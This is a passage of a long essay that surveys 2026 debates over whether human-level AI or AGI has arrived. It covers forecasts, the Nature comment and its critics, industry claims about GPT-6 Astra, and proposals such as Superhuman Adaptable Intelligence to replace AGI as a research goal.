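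The institute's survey asked when an AI model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Everyone had the same definition, so the nine-year gap reflects disagreement about the pace of progress.

Politics also affects the forecast dates. *Forecasting AGI*, which compares forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, argues that the chance of AGI should rise more slowly after 2029, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may be harder to build than people expected, and governments will have had more time to agree on a pause.

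The gap between Metaculus' 2030 and the panel's 2050 reflects all of this, and nobody can separate the causes exactly without asking both groups the same question. But the experts seem to expect slow progress. When the survey began, the best 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year from there, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, well before the experts' date of 2030. Their date for AGI could still be right, because most desk jobs involve much besides software.

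## The claims of 2026 that human-level AI has arrived

Metaculus forecasters and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts disagree about when general AI will arrive, but most think it hasn't yet. In 2026, four academics, the head of the leading AI chipmaker and the president of OpenAI said it had.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an invited comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They answer yes, and their subtitle is "The evidence is clear".

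They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the comment, they don't require the system to be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain does or be better than people. They compare it with an individual, since nobody expects one person to be able to do everything before calling that person intelligent. This avoids the problem with Nilsson's employment test, which only humanity as a whole can pass.

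Chen and colleagues say there is no exact threshold for general intelligence, only clear cases. People have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't. To place LLMs, they look at three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Did leading LLMs meet it in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
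| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not required |

The argument from this evidence to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. We can't directly check whether other people understand what they say, so we judge by their conversation and their ability to solve problems. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, and point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

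A machine can reach the second tier without having all the abilities below it. A person who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember a shopping list from last week, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the ten-area test and zero for storing long-term memories. Expert performance is therefore weaker evidence of ordinary abilities in an LLM than in a person, and the definition requires almost all of the ordinary abilities.

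### Five minutes of small talk

The evidence for the lowest tier includes an experiment with human judges. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. (Benjamin Bergen, who ran the study with Cameron Jones, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment.)

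Each judge exchanged text messages with two partners at once on a split screen. One was another participant and the other was a machine, and both tried to seem human. After five minutes, the judge decided which partner was the person. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time.

| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
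| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of written instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's knowledge or its ability to solve problems.

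Judges mostly didn't test intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The median conversation was eight messages long. The reason judges gave most often for their choices was style, such as a typing error that seemed human. They were unusually accurate when they identified a partner as human for not knowing something an AI would have known.

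The study is good evidence for the narrower claim that an LLM can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat without most people noticing. That ability should worry anyone who runs a bank's helpline. The study doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could pass as human for two hours against judges trying to expose it, as Metaculus' harder question requires.

GPT-4.5's failure without the persona says just as little about its intelligence, since being too clever can give a machine away.

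### A body, a will and a library

Chen and colleagues spend much of the comment answering objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes several of their answers, and some professional philosophers replied to the post.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs have no body by noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. They add that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked sense over the radio. Daniel Story replied that this conflicts with the definition of AGI. If AGI means doing nearly everything that people do with their minds, and that includes controlling their movements, the alien doesn't qualify, however clever it is. Chen and colleagues also call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias, although their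 own standard for AGI is a human one.

They could avoid this problem by saying that movement isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room to omit it. Either answer would be reasonable, but it would make their AGI very different from LeCun's human-level AI, which must be able to clear the dinner table.

They accept that LLMs don't set their own goals and usually wait for a user. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner was shocked by how briefly they dealt with agency. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, so an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

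Conner's point is stronger if one considers the tasks. Running a project for a month is something people do with their minds, and a machine that only answers questions can't do it, so the definition still requires some initiative.

The third objection is that LLMs need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. But the gap in data between LLMs and children is far larger than ten to one. By LeCun's latest figure, an LLM trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, roughly 170,000 years to read.

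The chess analogy is about what a player can do now, so the size of the gap doesn't refute it. The analogy fails if intelligence means the ability to learn, as LeCun and Chollet define it. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would bet on the one who mastered chess in a year.

Another objection is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail at anything new. The olympiad results in the expert tier count against the claim that they must fail at anything new, since organisers set new problems each year. It is harder to say whether recombining patterns is understanding if it solves new problems. Critics also object that LLMs lack a model of the world, but Chen and colleagues say a system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. GPT-5 can predict what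 happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. LeCun wants more than that, because a robot needs to know where the pieces will go.

### High scores and sturdy abilities

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in *Nature*, and a longer version appeared in Marcus's newsletter. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accept that LLMs do well on benchmarks, talk fluently about many subjects and have solved some open problems in mathematics. They deny that this amounts to general intelligence, which they say requires flexible, reliable competence in situations the system hasn't met before.

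They give several reasons to distrust the scores. Developers can train a model on a benchmark or on data that closely resembles it. Judges can be gullible, as they were with Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by posing as a teenager. A model that scores well may also do worse when conditions change slightly. In the medical research they cite, models still answered correctly when key information was missing, which suggests the models weren't using it, but their performance became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

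They also argue that quite different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen. Few would say the pigeons had a general concept of a person. In a recent comparison, LLMs and people often gave news sites the same reliability ratings, but people became cautious when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident.

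The economic evidence is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that few firms earn much from it. Both depend on how fast companies reorganise their work, as well as on what AI can do. Chen and colleagues had already complained that the industry confuses intelligence with profitability, and they are right, since even a very capable system doesn't raise productivity if nobody uses it.

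They also answer that humans misremember, fall for illusions and assert falsehoods with confidence, so "hallucination" can't disqualify a machine. One reader of Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, while an LLM's errors are much harder to predict. This matters a great deal to an employer, who can ask the professor to check the answers she is unsure of.

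Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the comment of weakening the historical meaning of AGI. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition supports their emphasis on breadth, but Legg and Hutter's measure comes in degrees and sets no threshold, so somebody still has to decide how much is enough. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical blog post, finds a different slip in the comment, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and objects to the question even more than to the argument.

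Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can check. If models do badly whenever a task changes slightly, Chen and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. The studies in the reply mostly concern older models. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is newer evidence against the critics, but the OSWorld 2.0 results of June 2026 support them, since agents did far worse on long computer tasks than on short ones.

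### The look-up table

The philosopher Edward Feser objects on different grounds, arguing that intelligence is not defined by behaviour. If he is right, a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent person without being intelligent, so better test results wouldn't settle the matter.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, gave the standard example in his reply to the Daily Nous post. A machine that looked up its answers in a table, with a sensible answer for every possible conversation up to some length, would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible strings of 500 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants that nobody could build the machine, but thinks this doesn't matter because the example only has to show that behaviour and intelligence are different.

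It does show that, but it doesn't show that LLMs are like the table. Maudlin then says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being bigger than the universe, which assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, the point he needs to prove. A model that fits on a few racks of computers can't have stored every answer, so it must be doing something else.

His better argument accepts that behaviour is evidence and asks how much. It can be put as a rule for updating odds:

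odds after = odds before × P(answer | intelligent) / P(answer | not intelligent)

Suppose an intelligent candidate answers an exam question correctly 90 per cent of the time. A person who doesn't understand the subject might get it right 10 per cent of the time, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that the candidate is intelligent by nine. A machine that has read millions of similar questions might get it right 80 per cent of the time without understanding anything, so each correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.125. Ten independent correct answers would multiply the odds by more than three billion for the person and by about three for the machine.

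So it is reasonable to want more evidence from an LLM than from a student. But less extra evidence is needed when the problem is unlike anything in the training data, because the LLM then has no similar answers to draw on. This wouldn't persuade Maudlin, who said no when another reader asked whether any output could be good enough by itself.

For many purposes, only philosophers need to consider his answer and Feser's. A translator replaced by a machine loses her job even if the machine is only a look-up table. But the question is harder to avoid for anyone who wants to know whether a machine has a mind.

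### Jensen Huang's two announcements

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said twice in 2026 that AGI had been achieved. In the spring he said on Lex Fridman's podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI." Field (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* that he then seemed to retreat a little from the claim.

Huang's standard was very modest. According to the magazine R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

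A billion dollars sounds like a lot to ask, but the standard requires only one success. If 100,000 agents each released an app, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of a hit, the probability of at least one hit would be

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent.

The typical agent in this crowd would be useless. Huang's definition also leaves out everything after the launch, such as keeping customers and paying staff, which is most of what people who run companies do.

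On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". This time he did not define the term. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra's training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and promised 400,000 more processors. TechSpot (2026) remarked that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell chips.

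Jensen Huang may still be right that AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes, however, that on the same day the chief scientist of OpenAI, which built the model, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, then accused Marcus of raising his standard for AGI. It notes that he had helped write the ten-area definition of AGI, and complains that he now pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had said that doing at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. The complaint has some force, because Marcus could have asked for Astra's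 score on the definition he already had.

### Greg Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful. In the spring he said he was "70 to 80% there", and unlike Huang in September, he explained what he was waiting for. R&D World quotes him as expecting AGI within a couple of years. Its abilities would still be uneven, but their minimum level would be high enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

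This definition is useful because it is about the machine's weakest results. Brockman admitted at the time that AI was superhuman at many things but still struggled with some very basic ones.

By September he had changed his mind. At the launch of Astra he said it wasn't unreasonable to think that we are now in the AGI era, and that people might one day see Astra as its beginning. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a historical claim, not a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without most of the features of today's phones.

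Brockman went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there," though no well-defined moment had marked AGI's arrival. Earlier in the interview he had praised Alan Turing for seeing that "intelligent" is not well defined and replacing it with something one could test, but he proposed no such test for AGI.

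His own definition from the spring would have been a good candidate, but Astra's published results don't obviously meet it. OpenAI reports 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, all tests of agents' work on computers. People might also score badly on some of these tests, so the figures don't prove that Astra is below human level, but they do make it hard to say that Astra can handle almost any computer task. Bauschard, who calls Astra "proto-AGI", adds that nobody has shown it to be better than people at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter.

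### Astra and the tests that researchers had proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, the research association behind the annual AGI conference, examined the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, while warning that no test is generally accepted.

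The long list of tests and measures includes Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, and newer measures such as METR's time horizons. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't account for. Other entries concern robots in unfamiliar places, scientific discovery without human help, and driving.

Astra's best results are on ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics, where it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Using tools, it scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. On many of the other proposed measures, nobody had tested Astra directly, so for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test the AGI Society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models.

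GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test is weaker evidence than it seems that Astra would also pass. Astra is much more capable, but GPT-4.5 passed only when it pretended to be a shy young person, and improving a model's mathematics doesn't necessarily make it better at playing a character.

The AGI Society warns against a similar mistake in the other direction, which is to count the combined abilities of two systems as Astra's alone. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra helped to formalise and check it.

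### Older and newer claims

Some people think all these announcements came late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, an AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here. Interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from skill, so in his view AGI needn't be good at anything in particular. He considers the first LLMs general, though they were barely articulate, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, whereas a calculator is superhuman but narrow.

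Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser that something is still missing. Joscha Bach wants a system that learns and reasons much better than people do after reading much less, which is a fine goal but a standard no human meets. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, though faster. A machine that can do whatever an accomplished AI researcher can do, in less time, would count as human-level on most readings, so his objection presumably rests on the creative spark.

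In November the claims shifted to superintelligence. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to 76,000.

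Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. He didn't say which model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun replied with his usual example of the 17-year-old learning to drive, and added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old.

The proof is relevant to the third tier in the *Nature* comment, which requires revolutionary breakthroughs. It is hard to dismiss as recombined training data, since there was no known proof to copy. But Alpöge is a mathematician, and VentureBeat says that people still choose the problems in such work and supply the initial strategies. The joint result doesn't show what Claude or Alpöge could have done alone, though 167 years of failure by other mathematicians is some evidence that Alpöge would not have found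 the proof without Claude.

### What each side is measuring

| Who | Claim | Which human | Which tasks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | LLMs are generally intelligent | An individual person | Almost all cognitive tasks | No exact line |
| Huang, spring | AGI achieved | None named | Creating a hit app | Worth a billion dollars, briefly |
| Brockman, spring | 70 to 80% there | People in general | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | A high minimum level, with no figure |
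| Brockman, September | The AGI era has begun | None named | None named | Hindsight |
| Huang, September | AGI has arrived | None named | None named | None |
| Agüera y Arcas | AGI came with language models | None needed | An open-ended range | Breadth, at any level of skill |
| Musk, November | Superintelligence has arrived | None named | Mathematics, by implication | None |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Not AGI | None named | A wide range, including unfamiliar ones | Reliable and flexible, with no figure |
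| LeCun | Not superintelligence | A 17-year-old, an eight-year-old | Driving, physical tasks | Learns as quickly as they do |

LeCun and Musk can reach different conclusions without disagreeing about the facts. LeCun can accept the proof, and Musk knows how well his cars drive. Chen and colleagues and their critics likewise agree that LLMs solve hard problems, make strange mistakes and can't do physical tasks such as cooking, but they disagree about which of these facts matter when judging whether AI is human-level.

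They do dispute how well LLMs cope when a task changes, and more tests could narrow that disagreement. How much of the Riemann proof was Claude's own work is also a question of fact, and Alpöge's records might help answer it. Tests will not settle for Feser and Maudlin whether the right behaviour is enough.

### Arriving somewhere without a border

People argue more about AGI as the machines get better. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares this to approaching a region with vague boundaries. Everyone agrees that you haven't arrived when you are far away, but as you get close, people who draw the boundary in different places start to disagree.

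The January 2025 blog post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* had made a similar comparison with a holiday in New York. Friends setting out from another continent can agree on the destination without asking whether they mean the state, the city or a particular Broadway theatre, but they have to settle that once they land.

Suppose ten people each put the border of a region at a different distance from your home, from 991 to 1,000 kilometres in steps of one. After 500 kilometres, all ten say you haven't arrived. At 995.5 kilometres they split five to five, so 25 of the 45 possible pairs disagree. At 1,001 kilometres, all ten agree that you have arrived. Nobody bothered to settle the border before you set out because the choice changed the distance by less than one per cent.

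This fits the history quite well. In 2005 almost no one needed to know whether AGI included housework, because no machine could do office work either. It also suggests the argument should fade as machines meet the remaining definitions of AGI.

Definitions of "human-level" differ widely. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI met his in the early days of language models, while LeCun's may not be met for many years. People could therefore disagree for decades, and a loud argument about whether human-level AI has arrived would show only that machines are somewhere between the least and most demanding definitions. Money and pride can also cause such arguments.

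A reader of the 2025 post raised a further difficulty in *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*. He defines AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy. Other people's disagreement about whether AGI has arrived gives him no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon, because it is evidence about the average meaning of the word, which is far from his own. Similarly, someone waiting for a robot that can clean an unfamiliar house can't use the dispute over Astra to estimate how long the wait will be.

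## Proposals to aim at something other than human level

Several researchers doubt that human-level AI is worth aiming for, which people who argue about whether it has arrived mostly take for granted. LeCun and three co-authors would aim for fast learning instead, and a group of 16 researchers wants many specific goals rather than one. An economist wants machines to extend what workers can do rather than imitate them, and a physicist wants powerful tools that never become independent agents.

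### Are humans general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) begin *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the paper LeCun co-wrote, by denying that human intelligence is general. People usually call it general either because an ordinary adult can do many different things or because a person can train for almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, since people first define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it.

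In their view, evolution made humans good at what survival required, which is why we find walking easy and chess hard. For computers the reverse is true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and that a program that beats him isn't especially hard to write.

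The chess example shows that there is a low limit to how well people can play chess, but generality depends on how many things one can learn. Someone who speaks passable Spanish, plays weak chess and can mend a tap is more general than a program that beats Magnus Carlsen at chess and does nothing else. The example of echolocation, which some animals use and people can't do well, is better, although some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues.

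LeCun had already made the argument on a podcast in 2025, where he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis considers a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and today's large AI models both roughly qualify. He grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone the Boeing 747. Elon Musk wrote that Hassabis was right.

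Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two, because humans have neither. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention. They can handle only a sliver of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't see the problems they can't handle.

People can certainly solve only a tiny share of all possible problems. For example, a panel of 20 switches has 2²⁰ settings, or about a million. If a rule determines whether a lamp lights up for each setting, there are about 2 to the power of a million possible rules. Almost all of them are just lists of a million arbitrary answers, which nobody could memorise or would want to. The rules worth learning, such as "the lamp lights when the third switch is on", are among the very few with a pattern. The share of all possible problems that people can solve is therefore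 a poor measure of how general they are in the world they live in.

Nothing is general by LeCun's standard, but Hassabis's has the opposite problem because nearly every computer meets it. Even a home computer from the 1980s could compute anything a brain can, given unlimited time and memory and the right program. It would be more useful to measure how many of the problems people actually face can be solved by a system that has a reasonable time to learn and solve them.

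The two men disagree less about current AI. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both said LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called today's systems "nowhere near" it.

### Feasible, consistent, assessable

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three criteria for a definition that is to guide a whole field. The goal has to be feasible, at least in theory. It has to be consistent, so that anything called general really is general. And it has to be assessable, with a clear measure of progress. They find that the best-known definitions of AGI each fail at least one:

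| Definition | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not consistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Can do nearly any cognitive task humans can (Hassabis) | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks and omits physical ones |
| Acquires skills efficiently (Chollet) | Not consistent | Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
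| Does a wide range of tasks at human level or above (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible | Requires performance instead of learning |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | Covers every computable environment |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not consistent, not assessable | Covers only some tasks, and testing it needs ever more benchmarks |

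OpenAI's definition has two verdicts because the paper lists it twice, once crediting it to Morris and colleagues.

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, so dropping "AGI" from their title would remove the inconsistency. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because researchers who think humans are general will try to copy humans, which they consider too modest an aim. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it doesn't make the definition inconsistent.

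Majumdar agrees that nothing is general in the absolute sense. A definition that covers every possible task includes some that no computer can solve, and the meaning of a narrower definition depends entirely on which tasks it covers. But he concludes that people should name the tasks, which would let them keep the word "general" without contradiction. This would also make the definition by Morris and colleagues defensible, since "a wide range of tasks" needn't be infinite.

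### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The proposed replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It doesn't need to be good at all of these tasks at once. SAI is measured by how quickly the system learns new skills.

The paper proposing SAI criticises human-centred goals, but its definition of SAI still relies on a comparison with humans. The standard is demanding, because the machine has to be able to exceed people, and again the definition doesn't specify which people. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about which tasks count. Its formal definition covers "any task humans can do", but its abstract covers only the important ones.

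Earlier definitions also emphasized learning. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, survey several of them, including Wang's 2019 definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call it general and reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

The slogan of the SAI proposal is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry, yet SAI has to be capable of learning either job. The sensible reading is that one kind of learner should produce many specialists, as one school produces future surgeons and plumbers. On that reading, the learner is still general, even though each specialist isn't. Most people would call a machine that could master any human occupation a general intelligence, whatever job it was doing at the time.

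### No free lunch

The main theoretical support for specialisation is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, for any two methods A and B of searching for solutions,

average score of A over all possible problems = average score of B over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a lamp is either on or off in each minute, and you have watched it for three minutes. One method predicts that it will stay the same in the fourth minute, and another predicts that it will change. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible four-minute histories, and each method is right in exactly eight of them, so neither is better over all possible histories.

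Real lamps, however, usually stay as they are from one minute to the next, so the first method is right nearly every time. The theorem gives every conceivable problem equal weight, including those without any pattern, but problems don't all arise equally often in the real world. The theorem rules out a single method that is best at everything, but not a single system that is very good at all the tasks people care about.

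Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with limited energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. But the number of useful tasks is finite, and many require the same skills. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing for 100 tasks. A hundred specialist systems would get ten units each. A single system might instead use 600 units for skills that all the tasks require, such as reading, and four for each task, so every task would benefit from 604 units.

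Learning one task can also make a system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Learning to fold laundry probably contributes little to predicting the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts those shapes, owes much of its success to concentrating on one problem. Engineers have to find out by experiment whether two particular tasks help or hinder each other.

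LLMs are the obvious evidence against this view, since a single model can translate, write programs and explain tax forms. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that many such models specialise internally by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. That description is fair, but it concedes most of the argument, because if having specialised parts makes a system specialised, any general system that anyone is likely to build is specialised too.

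LeCun's answer, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, relies on defining intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, regardless of how many skills a system already has. That definition is consistent with his view of LLMs, but it doesn't support the case for specialists, who do worst on new problems. LeCun himself has argued that an assistant must handle many rare requests that nobody foresaw.

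Specialist systems make most sense for a task like protein folding, where a single problem is valuable enough to justify its own system. For the thousands of small jobs in an office, one general system that does them all adequately will often be cheaper than building, testing and maintaining a separate program for each.

### Can anyone measure it?

Speed of learning sounds easier to measure than general ability. But a score still depends on which tasks the tester picks. Here are two imaginary systems and the time each needs to reach the standard of a paid worker:

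| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Reading X-rays | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Folding laundry | 57 hours | 10 hours |
| **Average** | **20 hours** | **10 hours** |

System B learns twice as fast on average. But if travel makes up 90 per cent of what users want and the other tasks 5 per cent each, the weighted average is about 4 hours for A and 10 for B, so A is faster.

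Those weights amount to a measure of usefulness. Goldfeder and colleagues require tasks outside the human range to have "utility", to exclude endless pointless ones, but they don't define the word and say its exact meaning is largely irrelevant to their argument. The meaning doesn't affect the claim that learning matters, but it does affect the score. Until someone defines utility, SAI doesn't meet their own third criterion, for much the same reason that OpenAI's definition doesn't.

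A tester would also have to decide whether to measure learning in hours, examples or energy, and how much prior knowledge to allow. An LLM trained on a million itineraries needs no time to learn to book travel, which could mean either that it learns instantly or that the task wasn't new.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that such choices are possible, because it gives systems unfamiliar games and counts their moves. Without its human standard, it would measure learning speed on one narrow family of tasks. GPT-6 Astra would do extremely well on that measure, although it comes from the line of models that LeCun advises students to avoid. The paper argues that fast learning favours world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from data without human labels. But it notes that self-supervised learning produced the GPT models and that SAI doesn't dictate an architecture, so a supporter of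 LLMs could adopt the goal too.

LeCun himself hasn't fully moved away from the term "human-level AI". In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he rejected the term AGI because human intelligence is specialised. He preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. Three months later he told an interviewer that scaling up LLMs wouldn't lead to "human-level AI". The SAI paper warned in February 2026 that relying too much on human-level metrics could set the wrong target, but his lecture slides that April still addressed people interested in human-level AI.

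The paper does allow human performance as a reference point early in development, and LeCun thinks AI is still at an early stage. He could therefore consistently treat human level as a landmark on the way to something else, though that would mean one of its best-known critics still finds it useful.

### Many goals instead of one

SAI would replace one north star with another. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think the field shouldn't have one. They list six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

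- It gives a false impression that researchers agree on their goals.
- It encourages bad science, because nobody can refute a claim about something undefined.
- It presents political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- It lets money or luck decide which goals researchers adopt.
- It uses "generality" to postpone decisions about what a system is for.
- It excludes most people and disciplines from the choice of goals.

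The scientific complaint is the most concrete. A researcher can try many things, find one that works, and write up the result as if it had been the hypothesis all along. A vague goal makes this easier because almost any good result can pass for progress towards AGI.

One reason for exclusion is that few universities can afford the computing that AGI research uses. Another is how laboratories measure value. For example, a speech program might serve 50,000 poor farmers whose language no current program understands. A laboratory that aims at "economically valuable work" and measures value by pay would give that program very low priority, however much the farmers wanted it.

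Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once, chosen with the help of the people affected. They can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. They still reject that approach, since people like AGI as a goal precisely because it unites the field, and the term now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

A defender of AGI could reply that a vague aim does little harm if researchers also have precise ones. "Curing cancer" is vague too, and it hasn't prevented researchers from testing particular drugs on particular tumours. OpenAI likewise combines a loose mission with a dated target for an automated researcher. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is even less specific than AGI. They can answer that researchers have established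 ways to test whether a product helps its users. The comparison with cancer research is limited, though, because contracts and headlines have depended on the term "AGI" in a way that they don't depend on the phrase "curing cancer".

### Imitating workers or extending them

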